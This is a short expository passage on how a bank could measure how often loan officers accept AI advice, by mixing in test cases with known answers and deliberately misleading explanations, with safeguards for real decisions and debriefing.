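A bank can estimate how often its officers accept the AI's advice by mixing test cases with known right answers into their work. Some cases would pair a wrong output with no explanation, some with an ordinary explanation, and some with a deliberately misleading one. *Beyond AI advice* measures acceptance only in cases where a person's first judgement disagreed with the AI, and separates right advice from wrong. If the bank recorded officers' first judgements, it could do the same and see how often they abandon a correct decision after seeing each kind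 of explanation. The bank would have to keep the test cases out of its real lending decisions and tell officers afterwards which explanations were false, so that they don't rely on the false reasons in later work.
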